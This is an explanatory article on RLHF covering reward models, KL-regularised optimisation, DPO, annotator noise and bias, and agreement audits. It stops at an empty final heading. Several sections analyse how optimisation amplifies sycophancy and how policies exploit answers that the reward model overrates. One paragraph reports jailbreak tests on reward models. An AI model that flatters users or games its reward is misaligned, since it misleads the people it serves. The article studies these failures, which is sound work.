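# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: noise, bias and cost over long training runs

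## How human comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In its usual form, people look at two outputs of the system and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that that network scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the developers of many leading language models have used some version of the method since.

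Annotators, the people who choose between answers, may be contractors, crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users. They make mistakes, favour certain kinds of answer, and cost money to ask again. A training run also uses their judgments far more often than they give them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 comparisons to train a language model to summarise. The model then practised on two million summaries, roughly 33 for every human label. The effect of an imperfect label on the finished system depends on how training uses that label.

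### Policies, rewards and why people compare

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do, and a reward is a number that measures how well the choice turned out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The policy maps the current temperature to a choice of heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches more or less at random. Over many trials, choices that earned reward become more likely, and the thermostat ends up heating the room when it is cold. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible answer. The reward is usually a single number for the finished answer.

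The thermostat's reward fits on one line. A reward for scrambling an egg is harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings, and that a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. A reward for a "clear explanation" or a "kind tone" is at least as hard to write. People can demonstrate a task instead, but only if they can do it themselves. Few people could steer a robot with many joints through a backflip, but most can see which of two attempts came closer.

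People are asked to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten mostly because their marks are inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with text. A comparison carries less information than a reliable score would, because it shows only which of two answers a person preferred, and both can be wrong.

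A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it and supply the reward at every step would be too expensive. So designers collect human judgments on a small sample and train a network, the reward model, to supply the reward for the rest.

### The loop

Training normally starts from a language model that developers have already tuned to imitate good answers. From there:

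1. The current policy produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. That pick is the comparison, or preference label.
3. The reward model trains on the collected comparisons until its scores predict the picks as well as they can.
4. The policy answers a large number of fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point.
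5. The developers either stop or go back to the first step with the improved policy.

Lambert reports that training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

### From comparisons to scores

Step 3 needs some assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

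$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards should each win 50% of judgments. A reward gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 5 predicts more than 99%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves the predictions unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

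The reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose final layer now outputs one number. It trains by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for $N$ comparisons with chosen answers $y_w$ and rejected answers $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss on that pair is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. A label for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, while a label for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. If 100 people judge the pair and 73 choose A, the two pushes balance (73 × 0.27 is about 27 × 0.73), and the gap settles at 1.

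Annotators never state how much better one response is than another, so the size of a learned reward gap comes from how often they agree. The training procedure can't distinguish a wrong label from a pair that the reward model has misjudged, so once the model has the order right, the wrong labels produce the largest updates.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single scale exists and that all annotators share it. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert points out that one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface's design. He adds that people's preferences over complex things can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

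### Optimising under a KL penalty

A policy that trained only to raise the reward model's score would drift towards whatever answers the reward model overrates. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving. With $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting policy, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

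The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. In practice, training subtracts this penalty from the score of each answer. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as at the start loses 2.3$\beta$ from its reward. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model is still valid. In their tests on writing style, where annotators judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

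This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the probabilities for each prompt still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, where the starting policy gives the better one 10% of the time and the reward gap is 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better answer rises to 23%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%. An answer that the starting policy would never give stays at zero, whatever its reward.

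Training amplifies the reward model's errors along with real differences in quality. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer by about 22,000. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but longer runs have more time to approach it, so a small error in the reward can have little effect early in training and a large effect later.

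Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can run the solution backwards and drop the reward model. Solve it for the reward, and $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other, so the extra term cancels. Write $s(x,y)$ for the part that is left, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$. Putting $s$ where the reward model's loss had $r$ gives a loss on the policy itself:

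$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO needs no sampling during training, which makes it much simpler to run. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Because DPO has no separate reward model, a mislabelled pair affects the policy directly.

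### Random error, systematic bias and outdated feedback

Restaurant reviews can have all three problems. A diner who means to give four stars but taps three has made a random error. Such slips favour no particular restaurant, so they mostly cancel out over a few hundred reviews. If one restaurant gives a free dessert to anyone who posts a review, systematic bias makes its average too high, and a thousand more reviews gathered the same way won't correct it. If the chef left in March, the reviews from February are outdated feedback, because they may be accurate but describe food that nobody can order any more.

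In RLHF, random errors occur when annotators misread an answer or click the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming that annotators choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer therefore never exceeds 95%, however far apart the two answers' scores are, which limits how much one absurd label can distort the scores.

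Systematic bias is a tendency, in one annotator or the whole pool, to pick the answer that is longer, has more formatting, opens with a stronger sentence, or agrees with the user. More labels from the same pool make the reward model more confident in the same wrong preference.

Feedback goes out of date mainly because the policy changes during training. Annotators judged the answers of an early policy, but the reward model then has to score the answers of a later one, including kinds that no annotator saw. The old labels are still correct for the pairs that were compared, but they provide little information about the new answers. Liu and colleagues stress that optimisation concentrates on the regions where the reward model scores too high, so good accuracy on the original comparisons guarantees little. People's preferences can also drift during and after labelling, as Lambert observes in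 the lecture.

Annotators can also disagree because they have different preferences, even when they label carefully. One may like short answers and another long ones. Whether a developer should treat this difference as noise depends on whose preferences the system is supposed to serve, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

### When people enter a long run

In offline collection, people compare the starting policy's answers once, before its training begins. Every later training step relies on the labels from these comparisons, which become more outdated as the policy changes.

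In periodic collection, people compare outputs in rounds, and between rounds the policy trains against a fixed estimate of what people want. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers sent annotators batches of paired summaries, some from the current policy and others from the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. They then fitted a reward model, optimised the policy against it, and could repeat the cycle. Commercial data collection also works in rounds. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first batches used mostly for calibration and often discarded.

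In online collection, people keep labelling while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward model before the first policy update and refitted it 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels collected so far. If the annotators fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up. Three quarters of the labels planned for the run itself were due by its halfway point. Christiano and colleagues also requested labels less often as training went on, because the policy needs a decent reward model from the start but still needs some fresh labels when it reaches new behaviour.

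Researchers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently when describing RLHF. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts RLHF as online whenever the reward model scores answers as the policy produces them, even if no person has labelled anything since the beginning, and acknowledges that other researchers call this offline. For errors in human feedback, the relevant distinction is when a person last labelled answers, so a run against a frozen reward model is offline by that standard.

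### From Atari to current training

Christiano and colleagues developed the loop on Atari games and simulated robots. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. By 2022 OpenAI was applying it to general instructions with InstructGPT, and then to ChatGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a later shift in the focus of training to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, whose developers ran reinforcement learning at large scale on problems where a program can check whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then train one general model to learn from them all.

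Developers still rely on human judgment where no checker exists, which according to Liu and colleagues includes helpfulness, safety, tone and style. The clearest recent example is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two of its models. One of the specialist models it describes is an "alignment teacher" for chat, which NVIDIA trained primarily with RLHF and newly collected preference data. For *GLM-5* (2026), the developers combined fixed rules with learned reward models in the last stage of reinforcement learning, and added answers written by human experts as examples of natural style.

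The annotators' role has changed in these systems, though, because the reward model is now often a full language model that reasons about two answers before it scores them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trains such a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded human preference. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach. Its RLHF data include HelpSteer3, which is a public set of human comparisons, as well as votes from users of the Arena website and synthetic examples for safety. It is harder to say how much the leading closed models still depend on people, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown.

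## What the mathematics says about random error and systematic bias

Random mistakes in comparisons mostly increase the number of labels a developer needs. Systematic mistakes can change which answers the reward model ranks first, and optimisation then enlarges the effect. Both results have short derivations, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for real annotators.

### Random flips

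Take two answers, A and B, and let $p$ be the chance that an annotator who never slips prefers A. Now suppose the annotator clicks the wrong button on a share $e$ of comparisons, whichever answer is better. The dataset shows A as the winner either because A won and the click was right, or because B won and the click was wrong:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips multiply the winner's margin by $1-2e$, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign while $e$ is below one half. When $e$ is one half, the labels are random, and when it is higher, they favor the wrong response more often than the right one.

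A smaller margin takes more labels to detect. With $n$ labels on a close pair, the sampling error in the recorded win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, with or without flips. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply the margin by $1-2e$, so the developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect it.

| Flip rate | Share of the margin left | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
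| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

For lopsided pairs the multiplier is larger. If A should win 90% of the time and a quarter of labels flip, A wins 70% on record, and measuring the margin equally well takes about nine times as many labels. (Such pairs need few labels to begin with.)

Christiano and colleagues' reward model assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which is a case of the same formula. A random answer is right half the time, so 10% random answers produce 5% flips, and $\tilde p = 0.05 + 0.9p$. The developer then needs 23% more labels. If an annotator guesses on half of all comparisons, the flip rate is 25% and the developer needs four times as many labels.

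Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a version of this result for direct preference optimization. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one grows with $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so holding the shortfall fixed again takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times the data. The proof assumes one known flip rate for all pairs, a simple policy that is linear in a fixed set of features, and a starting policy whose answers vary in all of those features. It also needs a corrected loss. With $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the usual loss when $w$ is the recorded winner and $l$ the recorded loser, that loss is

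$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}.$$

The terms with the wrong winner cancel when averaged over the flips, leaving the loss on clean labels. The correction also increases variance, because it adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the weight of every label, including the wrong ones. At a flip rate of 40% it adds 2, whereas the weight in ordinary DPO never exceeds 1. A very flexible policy could also memorise individual pairs and drive the corrected loss down without limit, which the theorem rules out by assuming bounded parameters. Developers don't know the flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

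A developer who ignores the flips will rank answers correctly but underestimate the reward gaps between them. At a flip rate of 25%, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.47 and a gap of 5 as 1.08. No estimated gap can exceed 1.10, because no answer wins more than 75% of recorded comparisons. The policy then moves less than it should, as though the KL coefficient $\beta$ were larger. Lowering $\beta$ restores some of the movement, but the gap of 5 will still look only about twice as large as the gap of 1.

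### Flips that depend on the answer

All of this requires the flip rate to be the same whichever answer deserves to win. Suppose instead that annotators who get tired of reading tend to pick the longer answer. When the long answer is better they record it wrongly 10% of the time, and when the short one is better they record it wrongly 30% of the time. If the long answer deserves to win with probability $p$, it wins on record with probability

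$$0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6\,p.$$

This exceeds one half whenever $p$ is above a third. A long answer that deserves to win 40% of the time is recorded as winning 54% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first. On evenly matched pairs, an auditor who measured only the overall flip rate would find 20%, the same as for annotators who make mistakes at random. The random pool would need 2.8 times as many labels to give the right ranking, whereas more labels from the tired annotators would make the wrong ranking more certain.

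When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of recorded comparisons, which gives it a reward bonus of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 58.

### Annotators who want different things

Labels can also conflict when nobody makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received and momentary errors of judgment, so the framework also covers random choice.

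A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the pool, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. It holds because, apart from the effect of a small regularisation term, fitting makes each answer's total predicted wins equal its recorded wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more recorded wins must have the higher score.

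The theorem also extends the result on random flips to more than two answers. Flipped labels generally don't fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly, but flipping changes every average win rate from $w$ to $e + (1-2e)w$, so the ranking of the whole pool stays the same.

Now let 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. On average A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.94. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Each comparison counts the same, even though the 60% only slightly prefer A and the 40% strongly prefer B.

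If annotators choose by Bradley–Terry, the result reverses. Someone in the majority picks A with probability $\sigma(0.1) = 52\%$, since the two answers are nearly equal to them. Someone in the minority picks A with probability $\sigma(-1) = 27\%$. Overall A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.525 + 0.4 \times 0.269 = 42\%$$

of comparisons, and B gets the higher reward. People who hardly care split almost evenly and cancel each other out, while people with strong preferences choose more consistently. So randomness in choice can carry information about how much people care.

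This depends on the kind and amount of randomness. Slips of the hand, unrelated to strength of preference, would move A's 60% towards 50% but never past it. If all annotators chose more decisively, as though every value were multiplied by 20, A would win 53% and rank first again. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator such a factor, a "rationality parameter" for how closely that person's choices follow the underlying reward. If the minority in the example paid no attention and chose at random, A would win 51.5%, and the minority's strong preference for B would not affect the ranking.

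The ranking of A and B also depends on which other answers annotators saw. In the earlier example, annotators always pick their favourite. If we add an answer C that everyone values at 0.5, A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though no annotator has changed their mind. Collecting comparisons from a new version of the policy changes the pool of answers in the same way, so the learned ranking of old answers may shift for reasons unrelated to quality.

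Annotators could exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average would drop to 40% and A would return to the top. Annotators may not do this in practice, since a contractor usually has no stake in the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones, which answer has the higher average value. Suppose the 40% in the example valued A at 0.95 instead of 0. Annotators who always pick their favourite would produce the same labels, but A would have the higher average, 0.98 against 0.94. Comparisons do recover the order of the averages if people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That is plausible for noisy judgment of similar answers, but much less so when one answer matters a great deal to a few people, as in their example of a college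 admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about grants for low-income students.

They also found the effect in real data. In half of the comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of the jailbreaks, one trained on the harmlessness half did so on 4%, and one trained on both halves did so on 25%. Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer and rank answers by the bottom of the range. The better of two versions cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers did not train a chatbot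 against these reward models. Ranking by the bottom of the range gives the most weight to whichever group likes an answer least, which makes sense for safety but is harder to defend for tone or style.

### Biased labels on a hidden set of prompts

Annotators may judge most prompts well and go wrong on a few, such as tax questions where a confident tone passes for knowledge. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a lower bound on the damage when the developer doesn't know which prompts those are. It has four parameters:

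- $\alpha$ is the share of prompts in the hidden set.
- $\delta$ is how far the labels there lean, so that one answer wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$.
- $\gamma$ is the value lost by using the wrong policy on that set.
- $n$ is the number of prompts the learner gets to see.

The argument compares two possible worlds that are identical except on the hidden set, where the good answers in one world are the bad answers in the other. A learner who can't tell the worlds apart has to settle on a policy that is wrong in at least one of them. Labels outside the hidden set give no help. Each label inside it contributes at most $\kappa = 4\delta\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\delta)$, roughly $8\delta^2$, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the learner would see in the two worlds. After $n$ prompts the total is at most $n\alpha\kappa$, and a standard inequality from statistics then gives

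$$\text{expected loss in the worse world} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\exp(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa).$$

Suppose the hidden set is 1% of prompts and the labels there split 55 to 45. After 5,000 prompts, the learner's expected loss is still at least 9% of $\gamma$ in one of the worlds. After 60,000, the number of comparisons Ziegler and colleagues collected for summarisation, the bound is below two millionths of $\gamma$. The gap in this theorem closes exponentially fast, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

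Gaikwad's remedy is a "calibration oracle", a test that flags whether a prompt belongs to the hidden set. The developer asks for labels only on flagged prompts and follows the majority. With the same numbers, about 920 labels bring the expected loss down to 1% of $\gamma$. The developer still has to search some 92,000 prompts to find the ones to label, so the oracle reduces only the number of labels needed. Someone who could write prompts that belong to the hidden set on demand would reduce the number of prompts as well. If the detector catches only half of the hidden set, the developer has to search twice as many prompts.

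However, the direction of the bias in Gaikwad's proof does not match the definition. Under the definition, labels on the hidden set lean towards the better answer in one world, where annotators are right, and away from it in the other, where they are fooled. But the better answer also switches between the worlds, so the two changes cancel and the labels are identical. The proof instead uses labels that lean opposite ways in the two worlds, which is what happens if annotators are weakly right in both.

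The theorem as proved therefore covers labels that lean only slightly toward the correct answer on rare prompts, which is close to random error. A perfect judge whose labels were flipped at random at a rate of $\tfrac12 - \delta$ would produce the same lean of $\delta$, and the label requirement of order $1/\delta^2$ is the earlier multiplier in different notation.

Taken literally, the definition describes a worse situation. If the labels are identical in both worlds, the developer can't tell which world is real, however many labels are collected. With equal stakes, any policy loses at least half of $\gamma$ in one of the two. The oracle doesn't help, because it identifies prompts in the hidden set but not whether their labels are right or reversed. The developer needs other evidence, such as an answer key, a later outcome or a judge without the same bias. Gaikwad proposes measuring the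 bias on a separate set of adjudicated comparisons, which would work if the adjudicators don't share it. The paper also proposes flagging prompts where two preference models disagree, but this would probably miss a bias that both models had learned from the same annotators.

The model is also simple in that one yes-or-no fact settles the right policy for the whole hidden set, and the bias stays constant over time. Real annotators probably have different biases on different kinds of prompt, which would leave more to learn. The paper describes simulations to illustrate the theory but reports no results from them.

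### How optimisation amplifies a bias

A biased reward affects users only through the policy trained on it. The solution to the KL-regularised objective is the starting policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so one can calculate how any trait of the answers changes as the KL penalty $\beta$ gets smaller. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) did this for agreement with a user's mistaken belief in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

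Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user's error and 0 if it corrects it. Let $t = 1/\beta$ stand for optimisation pressure. (Their paper writes $\beta$ for this reciprocal.) For a given prompt, the average of the trait under the optimal policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,\exp(t r)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(t r)\big]},$$

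where "ref" marks an average over the starting policy's answers. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathbb{E}_t[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_t[g]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r).$$

A trait becomes more common at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward, among the answers the policy currently gives. This happens whenever answers with the trait score higher on average, even if nobody meant to reward it.

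Suppose a policy agrees with users' errors 40% of the time, and a reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. That gap corresponds to annotators picking the agreeing answer 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of $\exp(0.5/0.25) = 7.4$, from 0.67 to 4.9, and the policy ends up agreeing 83% of the time. It would agree 52% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

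Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is small when the starting policy is already confident, because a trait that barely varies has almost no covariance with anything. This effect weakens under strong optimisation. A policy that starts out agreeing with errors 1% of the time does so 7% of the time after optimisation at $\beta = 0.25$, and 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis, models RLHF with the same exponential reweighting. In this analysis, the reweighting is beneficial while the objective is stable and matches true quality, but it amplifies error when the learned reward is misaligned. Gans also argues that training towards one fixed set of preferences makes a model less useful when objectives later change.

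### Where the reward gap comes from

If Bradley–Terry describes the annotators correctly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that annotators choose agreement over correction. Shapira and colleagues use this average to measure bias. A plain win rate can mislead. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth, which are extremely servile, win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the rare heavy defeats pull its average reward slightly below that of correction.

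The difference in average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only while the optimization pressure is weak. As $\beta$ falls, the highest-scoring answers count for more. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to 53% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 34% at $\beta = 0.4$, because the few high-scoring corrections then dominate. If instead a few flattering answers scored far above the rest, lowering $\beta$ would have the opposite effect. A reward gap measured at the start of a run therefore does not reliably predict whether agreement will rise or fall over a long one.

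Annotators may favour agreement because they find it kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. It would matter for developers who train on ratings from their own users.

### A penalty for agreement

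The same framework yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with users' errors no more often than the starting policy did. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with an error:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta) \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta) \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}.$$

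In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, $\lambda$ is exactly 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. Where reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take too much compute at scale, so there is also a version with a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady on average.

The penalty only stops agreement from rising, so a policy that starts out endorsing 40% of its users' errors will go on doing so. The developer also has to know which prompts contain an error and detect agreement reliably, including when an answer endorses a claim only through its framing. Any detector will miss some cases, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting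 a similar signal reduced flattery.

They did test the amplification itself, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

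So on most of these prompts, optimisation against the same reward models should make a system more truthful. The answers in the scoring test were written specifically for it, and a policy might rarely produce some of them unprompted. Best-of-N also optimises less strongly than a long training run. Still, the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of change on both groups of prompts. Experiments on flattery that train policies against biased judges are a more direct test.

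### Random error that remains in the reward model

Random flips average out over many labels, but a developer buys a limited number, so some error is left. That error is fixed while the developer trains against it, and the covariance formula applies to it just as it does to a bias.

The learned reward can be written as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + u$, with $u$ as the trait. If $u$ is uncorrelated with the true reward among the policy's answers, extra optimization pressure raises the average error at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ and the learned reward at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$. When error makes up a fifth of the learned reward's variance, a fifth of the apparent improvement comes from the policy finding answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

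Random mistakes affect a long run mainly by increasing the variance of the leftover error. When sampling noise causes this error, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels and rises with $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. Suppose error accounted for a fifth of the total variance with clean labels. If 25% of the labels were flipped, and the flips were corrected for without collecting more labels, the error variance would quadruple and its share would rise to a half.

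If true reward and error both follow normal distributions, the true reward still rises with optimisation pressure, but more slowly than the score. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few answers get scores that are far too high, can stop further optimisation from raising the true reward at all. Fresh labels reduce random error, because a second batch of comparisons is unlikely to contain the same mistakes as the first. But if annotators favour answers that agree with them, the second batch will contain the same bias.

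## Audits of how consistent annotators are

Developers rarely know the flip rate in their own data, because questions such as which of two apologies sounds kinder have no answer key. Auditors instead show the same pair of answers to two people, or to one person twice, and count how often the choices match.

### Agreement between people

In three influential datasets, two people picked the same answer roughly 63% to 77% of the time. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, while a separate group did so 77% of the time. The same year, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers made the same choice as its researchers about 63% of the time.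 OpenAI screened its annotators and worked closely with them, which may partly explain the higher agreement in its datasets.

Several later figures fall in the same range. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, has four human judgments for each pair of answers. An annotator matched the others 67% of the time, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models* (2024) cites agreement of 66% for the MT-Bench evaluation and 59.7% for UltraFeedback. For *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, people judged 100 prompts a second time, and agreement averaged 67.4%. In French, the model beat a rival on 72% of the prompts in the first round and 58% in the second.

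Agreement between annotators can be much higher when the answers differ more in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored responses from language models, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. A high correlation is easy to reach when the answers range from useless to excellent. In RLHF, the two answers an annotator compares often come from the same policy and are about equally good.

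If disagreement came only from random slips, these figures would reveal the flip rate. Two annotators who each flip a share $e$ of comparisons, independently of each other, agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, which rearranges to

$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1.$$

The left side is the quantity that sets how many extra labels a developer needs, so the multiplier is $1/(2a-1)$.

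| Agreement on two-way choices | Implied flip rate | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 13% | 1.9 times |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 67% | 21% | 2.9 times |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |

These flip rates are rough. The calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, so it overestimates the flip rate when annotators want different things. It also underestimates the rate when they share a bias, because two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree every time.

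### Correcting for chance

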